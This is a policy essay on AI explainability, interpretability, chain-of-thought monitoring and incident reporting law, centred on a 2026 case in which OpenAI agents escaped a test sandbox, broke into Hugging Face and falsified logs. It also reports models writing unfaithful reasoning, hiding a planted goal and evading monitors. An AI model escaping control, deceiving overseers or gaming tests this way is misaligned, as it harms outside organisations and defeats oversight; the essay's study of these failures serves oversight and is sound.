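To produce a counterfactual explanation, the bank first sets the result it is looking for. For example, if it lends when the predicted risk is 0.40 or lower, an applicant whose risk is 0.60 needs it to fall by 0.20. The bank then decides which facts may vary, excluding those the applicant can't change, such as age. Finally, it searches for the smallest change to the remaining facts that would have led to approval.

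Suppose this applicant's risk falls by 0.02 for every €1,000 less debt and by 0.01 for every €1,000 more income. The applicant would have got the loan with €10,000 less debt or €20,000 more income. The change in debt is smaller in euros, so the bank would write, "We would have lent to you if your debts had been €10,000 lower."

But Wachter and colleagues suggest scaling each change by how much that fact varies between people, instead of counting euros. If debts typically vary by €5,000 and incomes by €20,000, a €10,000 change in debt is two typical steps and a €20,000 change in income is only one. The bank would then tell the same applicant to earn €20,000 more. Both statements are true, but they amount to quite different advice, so it would be better to offer the applicant several counterfactuals than to let the software pick one.

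Counterfactuals suit an applicant who wants to know what to do next, and they come close to what the Court of Justice said might be sufficient. They can also reveal mistakes. An applicant who reads that her debts were too high may notice that the bank has counted a loan she has already repaid. Counterfactuals are much weaker evidence of fairness, because a model could penalise people for living in a certain neighbourhood and still produce an accurate counterfactual about debt. The advice may also no longer hold if the bank replaces the model before the applicant has paid anything off.

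### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks both methods address the wrong problem. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that organisations should use models simple enough for people to read.

She first argues that if a simple explanation matched a black box in every case, the bank could use the explanation as its model instead. Otherwise, the explanation is sometimes wrong. One that agrees with the model for 90% of applicants misdescribes the model's decisions about the other 10%, and the applicants can't tell which group they are in.

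Her second argument is that complicated models often have no advantage when the data consists of meaningful facts in a table. She compares COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, with a list of rules that a computer learned from data. The list predicts a new arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, which can draw on more than 100 factors. A defendant can check the rules by hand, but a typing error in the long COMPAS questionnaire may go unnoticed.

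More recent evidence supports her on accuracy. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of readable model with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. A black box might still predict better on a particular bank's data, but the bank can only know this by testing both kinds of model.

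The argument is much weaker for text and images. Rudin points to image models that compare parts of a picture with known examples, but nobody has a readable model that matches a large language model at understanding a doctor's notes. Explanations of a language model's decisions have to draw on its internals or its reasoning text, and both raise other problems.

Critics can also point out that a readable model isn't necessarily fair. The rule list above openly uses age and sex. Rudin's side reasonably answers that people can object to a rule they can see. A more practical obstacle is that companies can't charge much for a model that fits on a card, so they have little reason to offer one. Rudin suggests that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions where a readable model performs equally well. For a loan or triage system that uses a dozen recorded facts, it seems reasonable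 to expect the vendor to show that the black box offers enough benefit to justify using it.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

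### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Laws on high-risk systems assume that a person who understands a system's output will notice when it is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients who had breathing failure, using written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions shown to the clinicians came from deliberately biased models, one of which tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations highlighted the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

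| Help from AI | Diagnostic accuracy compared with no AI (73%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered only about two of the lost points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The highlighted areas were often irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have warned the clinicians, but most didn't act on it.

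The fluency of language models can make their explanations more harmful. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, even though the extra length didn't make it more accurate.

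Explanations don't reliably help even experts. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists trusted explanation tools such as SHAP too much and misused them. In *The Human Factor in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. The AI's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations cut it to 14.3, but this further improvement was not statistically significant, and some sonographers did worse with explanations than without.

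*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, and giving people explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference to this.

Explanations seem to help when checking them takes less effort than doing the task again. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) showed this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. When a maze was hard to solve alone, an explanation that was easy to check made people less likely to accept a wrong answer. This would also explain why sources help, since a reader can open and check them. Shapley values are harder to check, because a nurse who reads that blood pressure contributed 0.12 to a patient's score has no easy way to tell whether it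 should have.

A hospital testing whether explanations help its staff has to count their responses to correct and wrong advice separately. Suppose triage software gives correct advice in 80 of 100 test cases. Without explanations, nurses accept 70 of the 80 correct recommendations and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. If rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right decision, they get 80 cases right. With explanations, they accept 76 correct recommendations and 15 wrong ones, and get 81 right, but they now miss 15 of the software's errors instead of 10. If those errors make urgent patients wait, the explanations have made the hospital more dangerous.

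### What different groups want to know

The survey by Smith and colleagues suggests that notice laws reflect policymakers' priorities more than the public's. They asked 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 developers and 56 policymakers what mattered most to them when using it. All three groups put accuracy and privacy first, but policymakers were more likely than the others to want to know whether AI had produced something. Developers cared more than end-users about how the AI worked, and end-users were the most concerned with whether its output was true.

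The researchers also asked how important 13 kinds of information were and whether people's usual AI tool provided them. On a 100-point scale, the average gap between the two answers was about 35 points for end-users, twice the gap for builders. The gap for end-users was 55 points for indications of how confident the system was in its answer. These figures measure what people noticed, so some of the information may have been available where they didn't look.

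End-users rated sources more highly than the other groups did, which fits the evidence that sources help people reject wrong answers. They also cared more about the system's limits when the stakes were higher. Only 12% chose limits as one of the three most useful things to know for an everyday question, compared with 44% for a question about health. Developers often describe such limits in a system card, but only 29% of end-users had heard of system cards or used one. A warning that a chatbot can't rule out a heart attack therefore needs to appear in the conversation itself.

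## Explaining how a model works inside

Documents and tests record what a model did under the conditions tested. Safety also depends on what the model would do under other conditions, which is hard to predict without knowing why it behaved as it did.

Suppose two triage models each identify 95% of urgent patients in a test at city hospitals. One relies on pulse, blood pressure and breathing. The other has learned that patients who arrive by ambulance are usually urgent. The test doesn't reveal this difference, because most very sick people in the city arrive by ambulance. At a rural hospital, where relatives often drive patients in, the second model would leave people with heart attacks in the waiting room. A test at a rural hospital would show the problem, but only if somebody thought to run one. Even then, a frontier model might recognise the test and behave differently.

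Shapley values might expose the ambulance shortcut in a model that uses a dozen recorded facts. With a large language model, overseers instead have to study either its internal computations or its visible reasoning, the text that many models write before they answer.

### Finding features and tracing circuits

To explain how a language model works, researchers first need to break its computations into parts that a person can understand. Single neurons, the network's basic processing units, are a poor choice because each one typically responds to several unrelated things. This may be because models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

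Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. Their method has four steps:

1. They trained a replacement model that imitates the original's internal activity. It has 30 million units, called features, in place of the original neurons, and only a few are active at a time.
2. They labelled features by reading the texts that activate them. Some respond to Texas, for example, and others to the idea of a capital city.
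3. For a single prompt, they calculated how strongly the active features influence each other and the answer, then removed the weak links. What remains is an attribution graph, a map of part of the route from question to answer. Researchers call a group of features that work together a circuit.
4. They checked the map against the original model by suppressing or replacing features and seeing whether the answer changed as the map predicted.

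The fourth step matters most for judging a safety report, because the map describes the replacement model and is only a hypothesis about the real one. When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the map showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which helped produce the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that it used the intermediate step. The map also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so even this simple answer had more than one cause.

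To add 36 and 59, the model used two routes at the same time. One estimated the size of the answer and put it near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The map showed no sign of this method. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do arithmetic separately. A regulator who asks a model why it did something may therefore get a description of how a person would have done it.

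A medical example comes closer to the kind of explanation a hospital would want. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked the model which other symptom to check. It suggested disturbed vision. Features in the model for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never mentioned the condition. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem. The case was a textbook one, and the researchers warn against treating it as a reason to trust medical answers without an expert.

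### What these methods can support in a safety report

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even those explanations captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words, while modern models can reason for thousands of words.

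The method can still find things that a conversation wouldn't reveal. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. This version was reluctant to admit the goal when asked. The researchers found features for those biases active in every conversation, including those where the biases were irrelevant. But Anthropic planted the goal itself, so the result doesn't show how often the method would find a goal that nobody knew about.

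Failing to find a problem inside a model is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal. If they use a method that detects such goals a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers that chance only to 7.7%. A method that detects 90% of such goals would lower it to 1.1%. A developer who writes "we examined the model's internals and found no cause for concern" should therefore also report how often the same method found deliberately planted problems. Lindsey and colleagues say that a clean result from their method would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

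By late 2026 developers were using simpler tools for daily supervision. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* concluded in October that interpretability had produced valuable insights but not many practical techniques for supervising models. One technique in use is the probe, a small program trained to recognise a particular pattern in a model's internal activity. A probe doesn't explain how the model reached its answer, but it needs little enough computing power to run all the time. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI uses probes as its first layer of monitoring. Other models then review the monitored model's reasoning and actions, and the system alerts people if it finds evidence of a serious problem.

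The later layers of checking are necessary because misconduct is rare. Suppose one run in 10,000 involves misconduct, and a probe catches 90% of those runs but also flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million runs it would catch 90 of the 100 bad ones and raise almost 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. An alarm is therefore a reason for somebody to look at the run, but a lack of alarms doesn't show that the model is well behaved, because the probe would miss ten bad runs and detects only the kinds of pattern it was trained on.

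OpenAI has tested the whole system on a real incident. In July 2026 some of its agents escaped from an isolated environment and later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. When OpenAI replayed the records through its new monitors, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the monitors after the incident and knew what the monitors had to catch.

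### Why visible reasoning is informative

A model can do only a limited amount of computing before it produces each word. On a hard problem, it writes down intermediate results and reads them back, much as a person uses scrap paper. This text is part of how the model reaches its answer, unlike the account of carrying the 1, which the model wrote after answering.

A model's written reasoning gives overseers ordinary language that they can read and search automatically. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* concludes that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and final answers. According to Understanding AI, much of what is known about the Hugging Face incident comes from reasoning that the agents left behind. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute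 (AISI) and elsewhere, called such monitoring a unique opportunity for safety. It also warned that the opportunity might be fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions would affect it.

### When visible reasoning is unfaithful

A model's written reasoning is faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer. Anthropic's researchers could check this directly in a few cases. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its internal activity included the intermediate step that it wrote down. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When it was given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer.

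*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), also from Anthropic, measured this on a larger scale without looking inside the models. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), researchers gave two models test questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers and left out the hint.

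Both models are old now, and Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava criticised the measure in 2026, arguing that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never names it. For example, a model might examine the suggested answer more closely and write down real reasons in its favour. For some models, more than half of the explanations that the first test classed as unfaithful counted as faithful under other measures. The 25% therefore looks too low as an estimate of how much reasoning is faithful. These findings don't help an overseer who needs to know about the hint itself, because Claude's text didn't mention it in three cases out of four.

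Giving a monitor more text can also make it worse at catching violations. In a simulated security exercise run by AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It failed to flag 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The reasoning may have contained plausible excuses, or the two models may share blind spots because they are closely related. OpenAI's system card does not give the number of records or a cause, so it is hard to know how far the result applies elsewhere. In other experiments, seeing the reasoning helped monitors catch problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

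### Whether the reasoning is becoming less informative

Monitorability is how well overseers can tell what a system is doing from the available evidence. Two indirect measures of it have become common. One is how well a model solves problems without writing anything down, because a model that doesn't need the text may leave important steps out of it. The other is controllability, which is how often a model can change its reasoning text on request. In a typical test, the model has to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. High controllability is a bad sign, because overseers want the text to reflect how the model solves the problem, not to be composed for a reader.

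In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that most of the 13 or more models in a study scored below 10% for controllability, which looked reassuring. GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first model with such a score in its system card, scored 0.3%. Within months, OpenAI's newer models scored higher. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, the company's tests gave 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

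The four figures are not all comparable, because the 0.3% was for reasoning 10,000 characters long, or very roughly 2,500 tokens, while the other three were for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Models are less able to control longer reasoning, so the difference in length explains some of the gap between GPT-5.4 and Astra. The 1.7% and 60.9% figures can be compared fairly, and the rise between them is large.

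OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, looks at what affects how well people can monitor a model's written reasoning. The first factor is better pretraining, since models that predict text more accurately also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The second is architecture, the way the parts of the network fit together, since some changes let a model compute more between words. Understanding AI reports that GPT-6 Astra passes information through some of its layers more than once before it writes each token. OpenAI replies that the total depth of computing is still within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

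The other two causes are reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text that other models wrote. Both can give a model more control over its reasoning. Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. They don't treat this control as proof of deceit. Inc. Russia notes that in some of their tests, models with more control were no better at getting past a monitor.

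British tests support the same conclusion. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

Cost may push developers toward models that are harder to oversee. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with long reasoning sometimes matched a more powerful model with short reasoning. The small model is easier to oversee but needs more computing for each answer, which is expensive for a company that handles millions of requests.

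### What developers could report now

California's transparency report has no item on interpretability or visible reasoning. Nobody could yet give a full account of how a frontier model works inside, but developers could answer narrower questions:

- **Which safety claims depend on reading the reasoning?** OpenAI used monitoring of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning for some of its main evidence that the model behaves well. If a model's reasoning becomes less reliable, so does any claim that rests on it.
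- **How much does the reasoning help a monitor?** The developer would report how many known violations the monitor caught with the reasoning and without it, how many harmless runs it flagged, and the same figures for the previous model.
- **Did training reward or punish the reasoning text?** If a model loses marks for writing that it intends to cheat, it may stop writing so without ceasing to cheat.
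- **Did a change of architecture let the model do more before it writes?** The developer could report the effect on unwritten problem-solving without describing the design.
- **What did interpretability contribute?** A useful entry would state the method, how often it gave an answer, whether the researchers confirmed the finding by changing the model's internal activity, and how well the method finds planted problems.

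The training question has a precedent in OpenAI's 2026 disclosure that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training. The company's analyses found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. The disclosure is a good model for such an entry because it covers what happened, what the company checked and what remains uncertain.

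An entry on visible reasoning might read like this (the figures are invented):

> Our conclusion that the model does not sabotage code rests partly on its visible reasoning. In 400 test runs with a known violation, our monitor caught 352 when it read the reasoning and 280 when it saw only the actions. For our previous model, it caught 376 with the reasoning and 276 with only the actions. It wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless runs in each case. A grader saw the reasoning by mistake in 2% of training runs in March. We found no clear effect but could not rule out a small one.

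An official can see that the reasoning still helps, because it raises the share of violations caught from 70% to 88%. But for the previous model it raised the share from 69% to 94%, so the benefit has shrunk from 25 percentage points to 18. The official could ask what the developer plans to do if it shrinks again.

### The case for a duty to report, and the case for waiting

The main argument for acting now is that the property could disappear without outsiders noticing. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based partly on interviews with 25 experts, found that today's oversight methods largely work but depend on features of current models that may not last. It identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade, and warned that some of the loss could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the relevant properties.

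The extra work would probably be modest for the largest developers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company already evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. The company has also made most of its test datasets public, releasing them with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), along with code for a score called g-mean². This score multiplies the share of violations a monitor catches by the share of harmless runs it passes. A monitor that catches 80% and passes 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

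draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, asks every frontier developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to the length of the tasks they can do without written reasoning. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A score of 2 means it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. If the relationship is stable, outsiders could predict before a developer finishes a model that it will be harder to monitor through its written reasoning.

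The case for waiting to legislate is that the science is too new. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) acknowledges that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. The findings also keep changing. The study that The Decoder covered in March found that one kind of reinforcement learning cut controllability to less than a tenth in open-weight models, while Wang and colleagues found in November that reinforcement learning can increase it. Both may be right about the models they studied, but a legislator who had relied on the March result would have reached the wrong conclusion about Astra. Measures of faithfulness also give conflicting results, as the dispute about hints shows.

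A required score could also do harm. Developers that must publish one have a reason to train for it, and may produce reasoning that looks orderly and scores well but is no more faithful. But training might bring real improvement. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their own output, without using a monitor's verdict as the reward. Monitorability improved in all three models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. Nobody yet knows whether this would work on a frontier model under commercial pressure.

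These objections are strong against a legal pass mark but much weaker against a duty to answer factual questions. However immature the science is, a developer knows whether a grader saw the reasoning text and which of the developer's safety claims depend on that text. A regulator could require developers to describe how they make their measurements and to repeat each test on the previous model, and it could revise the list of tests every year. If the results turned out to mean little, the loss would be some staff time.

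A harder problem is that an honest report may change nothing. OpenAI wrote in GPT-6 Astra's system card that the model showed a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, but still released the model. Two months later it released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model was even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, and complains that the company doesn't seem to have a plan to fix the problem.

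Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 want more than disclosure. They wrote that companies should not go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability as long as they rely on it for safety. OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers for mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since made a related proposal. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he wants developers to agree on transparency standards and on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until monitoring reaches a defined milestone. Developers would first have to measure the same things in the same way, but even OpenAI's published controllability scores use different lengths of reasoning.

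## Reporting incidents and models used inside the company

A developer publishes a model's system card and sends the EU its Model Report around the time it releases the model. By then the developer may have trained the model for months, tested it with safeguards switched off and used it for its own research. A report at release can't prevent harm the model has already done, and the developer may never report on a model it doesn't release.

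A research model that OpenAI never meant to release led the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Incident reports and summaries of the risks from using models internally could cover such cases, but California law apparently required neither for this break-in.

### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well the research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could hack. Customers could already use a version of GPT-5.6 Sol. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking and put the models in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, AI agents running on these models reached the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its servers, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private collections of code.

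The agents broke in to get the answers to the test. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on an improvised message board came from those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer but believed the grading program would also check how they had found it. The program didn't check this, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

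Hugging Face discovered the attack itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wrote that AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish, but that it didn't know which model they used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later the two companies compared evidence and realised they were investigating the same attack.

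| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission. An OpenAI team notices some of this activity around the same time. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test. They decide that it can continue. |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service. It rebuilds the service and resumes the tests. |
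| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, which it detected earlier that week. |
| 19 July | An alert about agents in OpenAI's own network starts a new investigation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report. |

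In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. OpenAI's own monitoring did raise the alert, but readers couldn't tell that this happened three days after Hugging Face's announcement, or that there had been signs of trouble since May. OpenAI disclosed both facts in August and conceded that some of the early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

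Anthropic made its own disclosure on 30 July. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, models at Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to the working systems of outside organisations. Nobody outside the companies knows how many similar cases remain undisclosed.

### What California's law requires

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. In the text reproduced by AGORA, they are:

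1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
4. a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

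A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The state's form has to cover only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The developer can amend the report later. The portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* also takes reports from the public, so Hugging Face could have used it, but officials don't have to review public reports.

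Large developers also send the same office quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. The law sets no minimum standard for the assessments behind these summaries. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a duty of this kind gives companies a reason to assess less often or less rigorously. Even a good summary could reach the office almost three months after the events it describes. The law lets officials pass incident reports on to the legislature, the governor and the federal government but gives no such permission for the summaries, which only staff with a specific need may see.

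Starting on 1 January 2027, the office must also send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with combined, anonymous information about the incidents it has reviewed. The public will learn what developers have filed mainly through this report. It may be short, because so few companies train frontier models that describing even one incident could identify the developer, and because officials must leave out anything that would endanger trade secrets or security.

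### Whether OpenAI had to report to California

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and no one has suggested damage near $1 billion, so only the fourth definition could apply. The incident has to meet all of that definition's conditions.

The first is deception. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody had published evidence that the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Mission Local has since reported that METR, which investigated the incident with the research organisation Redwood Research, found that agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. This finding makes it much easier to argue that the agents were deceptive.

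KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the incident as falling under the exception for tests because it began in a safety evaluation. Arnold and Llerena reply that OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking on assigned tasks, not an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better, since the exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception against the developer.

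The hardest condition to meet is a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think a break-in with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. But OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions nobody directed, so it would be awkward for the company to argue that the same events revealed no increase in risk.

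The state has said so far that OpenAI did not have to report the hack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", but he spoke more than two weeks before OpenAI and METR published their findings. The Attorney General has opened an investigation. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, so officials may have learned a good deal about the hack anyway.

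The office's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is reasonable, because officials who received a notice about every failed test would soon stop reading them. But the current definition is too narrow. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often can't tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether the public is in more danger, until they have the facts that a report would contain.

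### Serious incidents under EU law

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, these include five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

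These duties probably did not cover the research model. Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. But GPT-5.6 Sol was already available to customers, and according to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on it copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The AI Office could argue that at least this part of the incident was reportable. OpenAI could answer that the version being tested had reduced safeguards and so was not the product it sold.

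| Law | Was a report due? | Recipient and deadline, if OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No, according to the state; unclear, according to Arnold and Llerena | Office of Emergency Services, 4 August |
| New York and Illinois | No, because neither law was in force; both use California's definition | State authorities, 23 July |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Doubtful for the research model, arguable for GPT-5.6 Sol | AI Office, without undue delay; 25 July under the code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches |

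All these dates depend on when OpenAI "discovered" the incident. One of its teams had seen agents on the internet in late May, but the managers who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. A deadline that starts at discovery is of little use if the people who notice a problem don't recognise it as an incident. OpenAI now plans written rules on which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate, and to whom.

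A second case, which OpenAI confirmed on 5 September, shows the same weakness. Its agents had occupied a disused German wiki for two months in the spring and left about 18,000 posts there, which went mostly unnoticed until outside researchers found them. OpenAI has filed a report on the wiki with the European Commission, which won't say when it received the report. TNW points out that the agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so none of the code's deadlines obviously applied.

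A separate rule, Article 73, applies to systems on the Act's high-risk list. According to the law firm Freshfields, it covers malfunctions that lead directly or indirectly to outcomes such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. If the hospital's triage software left a heart attack patient in the waiting room and the patient died, the vendor might have to report it, but only after triage software starts to count as high-risk in December 2027. No American law on frontier models would require a report of that death unless it resulted from a loss of control, resulted from a stolen or altered model, or was part of a catastrophe.

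### The reactions in Brussels and at OpenAI

Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that an agent had broken into another company's systems and "we learned of it from a corporate blog". His complaint is partly about the law, which may not have required OpenAI to tell anyone in Brussels first, and partly about the AI Office's capacity. TNW's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the office could not supervise compliance until 2 August, and that its unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 staff.

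On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had declined to support until the governor signed it. According to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger security requirements throughout a model's development.

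Some observers doubted OpenAI's motives. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, whose company specialises in AI control systems. Kimura thinks the new rules could form a "moat" around established companies because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for monitoring. OpenAI had made much the same point a year earlier, when it was arguing for fewer state rules. The objection depends on whom the amendment would cover, since most start-ups would be unaffected if it applied only to large frontier developers. Kimura also accepts that the protections may be necessary.

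Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested another motive, that OpenAI can boast about how well its unreleased models hack and then take credit for slowing them down. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed the substance of the request, because many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release. But he found it "a little funny" that OpenAI presented itself as a supporter of the law.

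As worded, the proposal would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the German wiki incident, where the agents took nothing confidential. It would also miss a model that secretly damaged its own developer's safety research. A better rule would require a report whenever a model gets around its developer's controls outside the limits of a test, whether or not it reaches someone else's data.

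### What a useful incident report contains

A developer could satisfy California's form with two sentences: "On 11 July a model under internal test gained unauthorised access to another company's systems. We have stopped the test." An official who read this couldn't tell whether the model had done something remarkable or had just taken advantage of a company's poor security.

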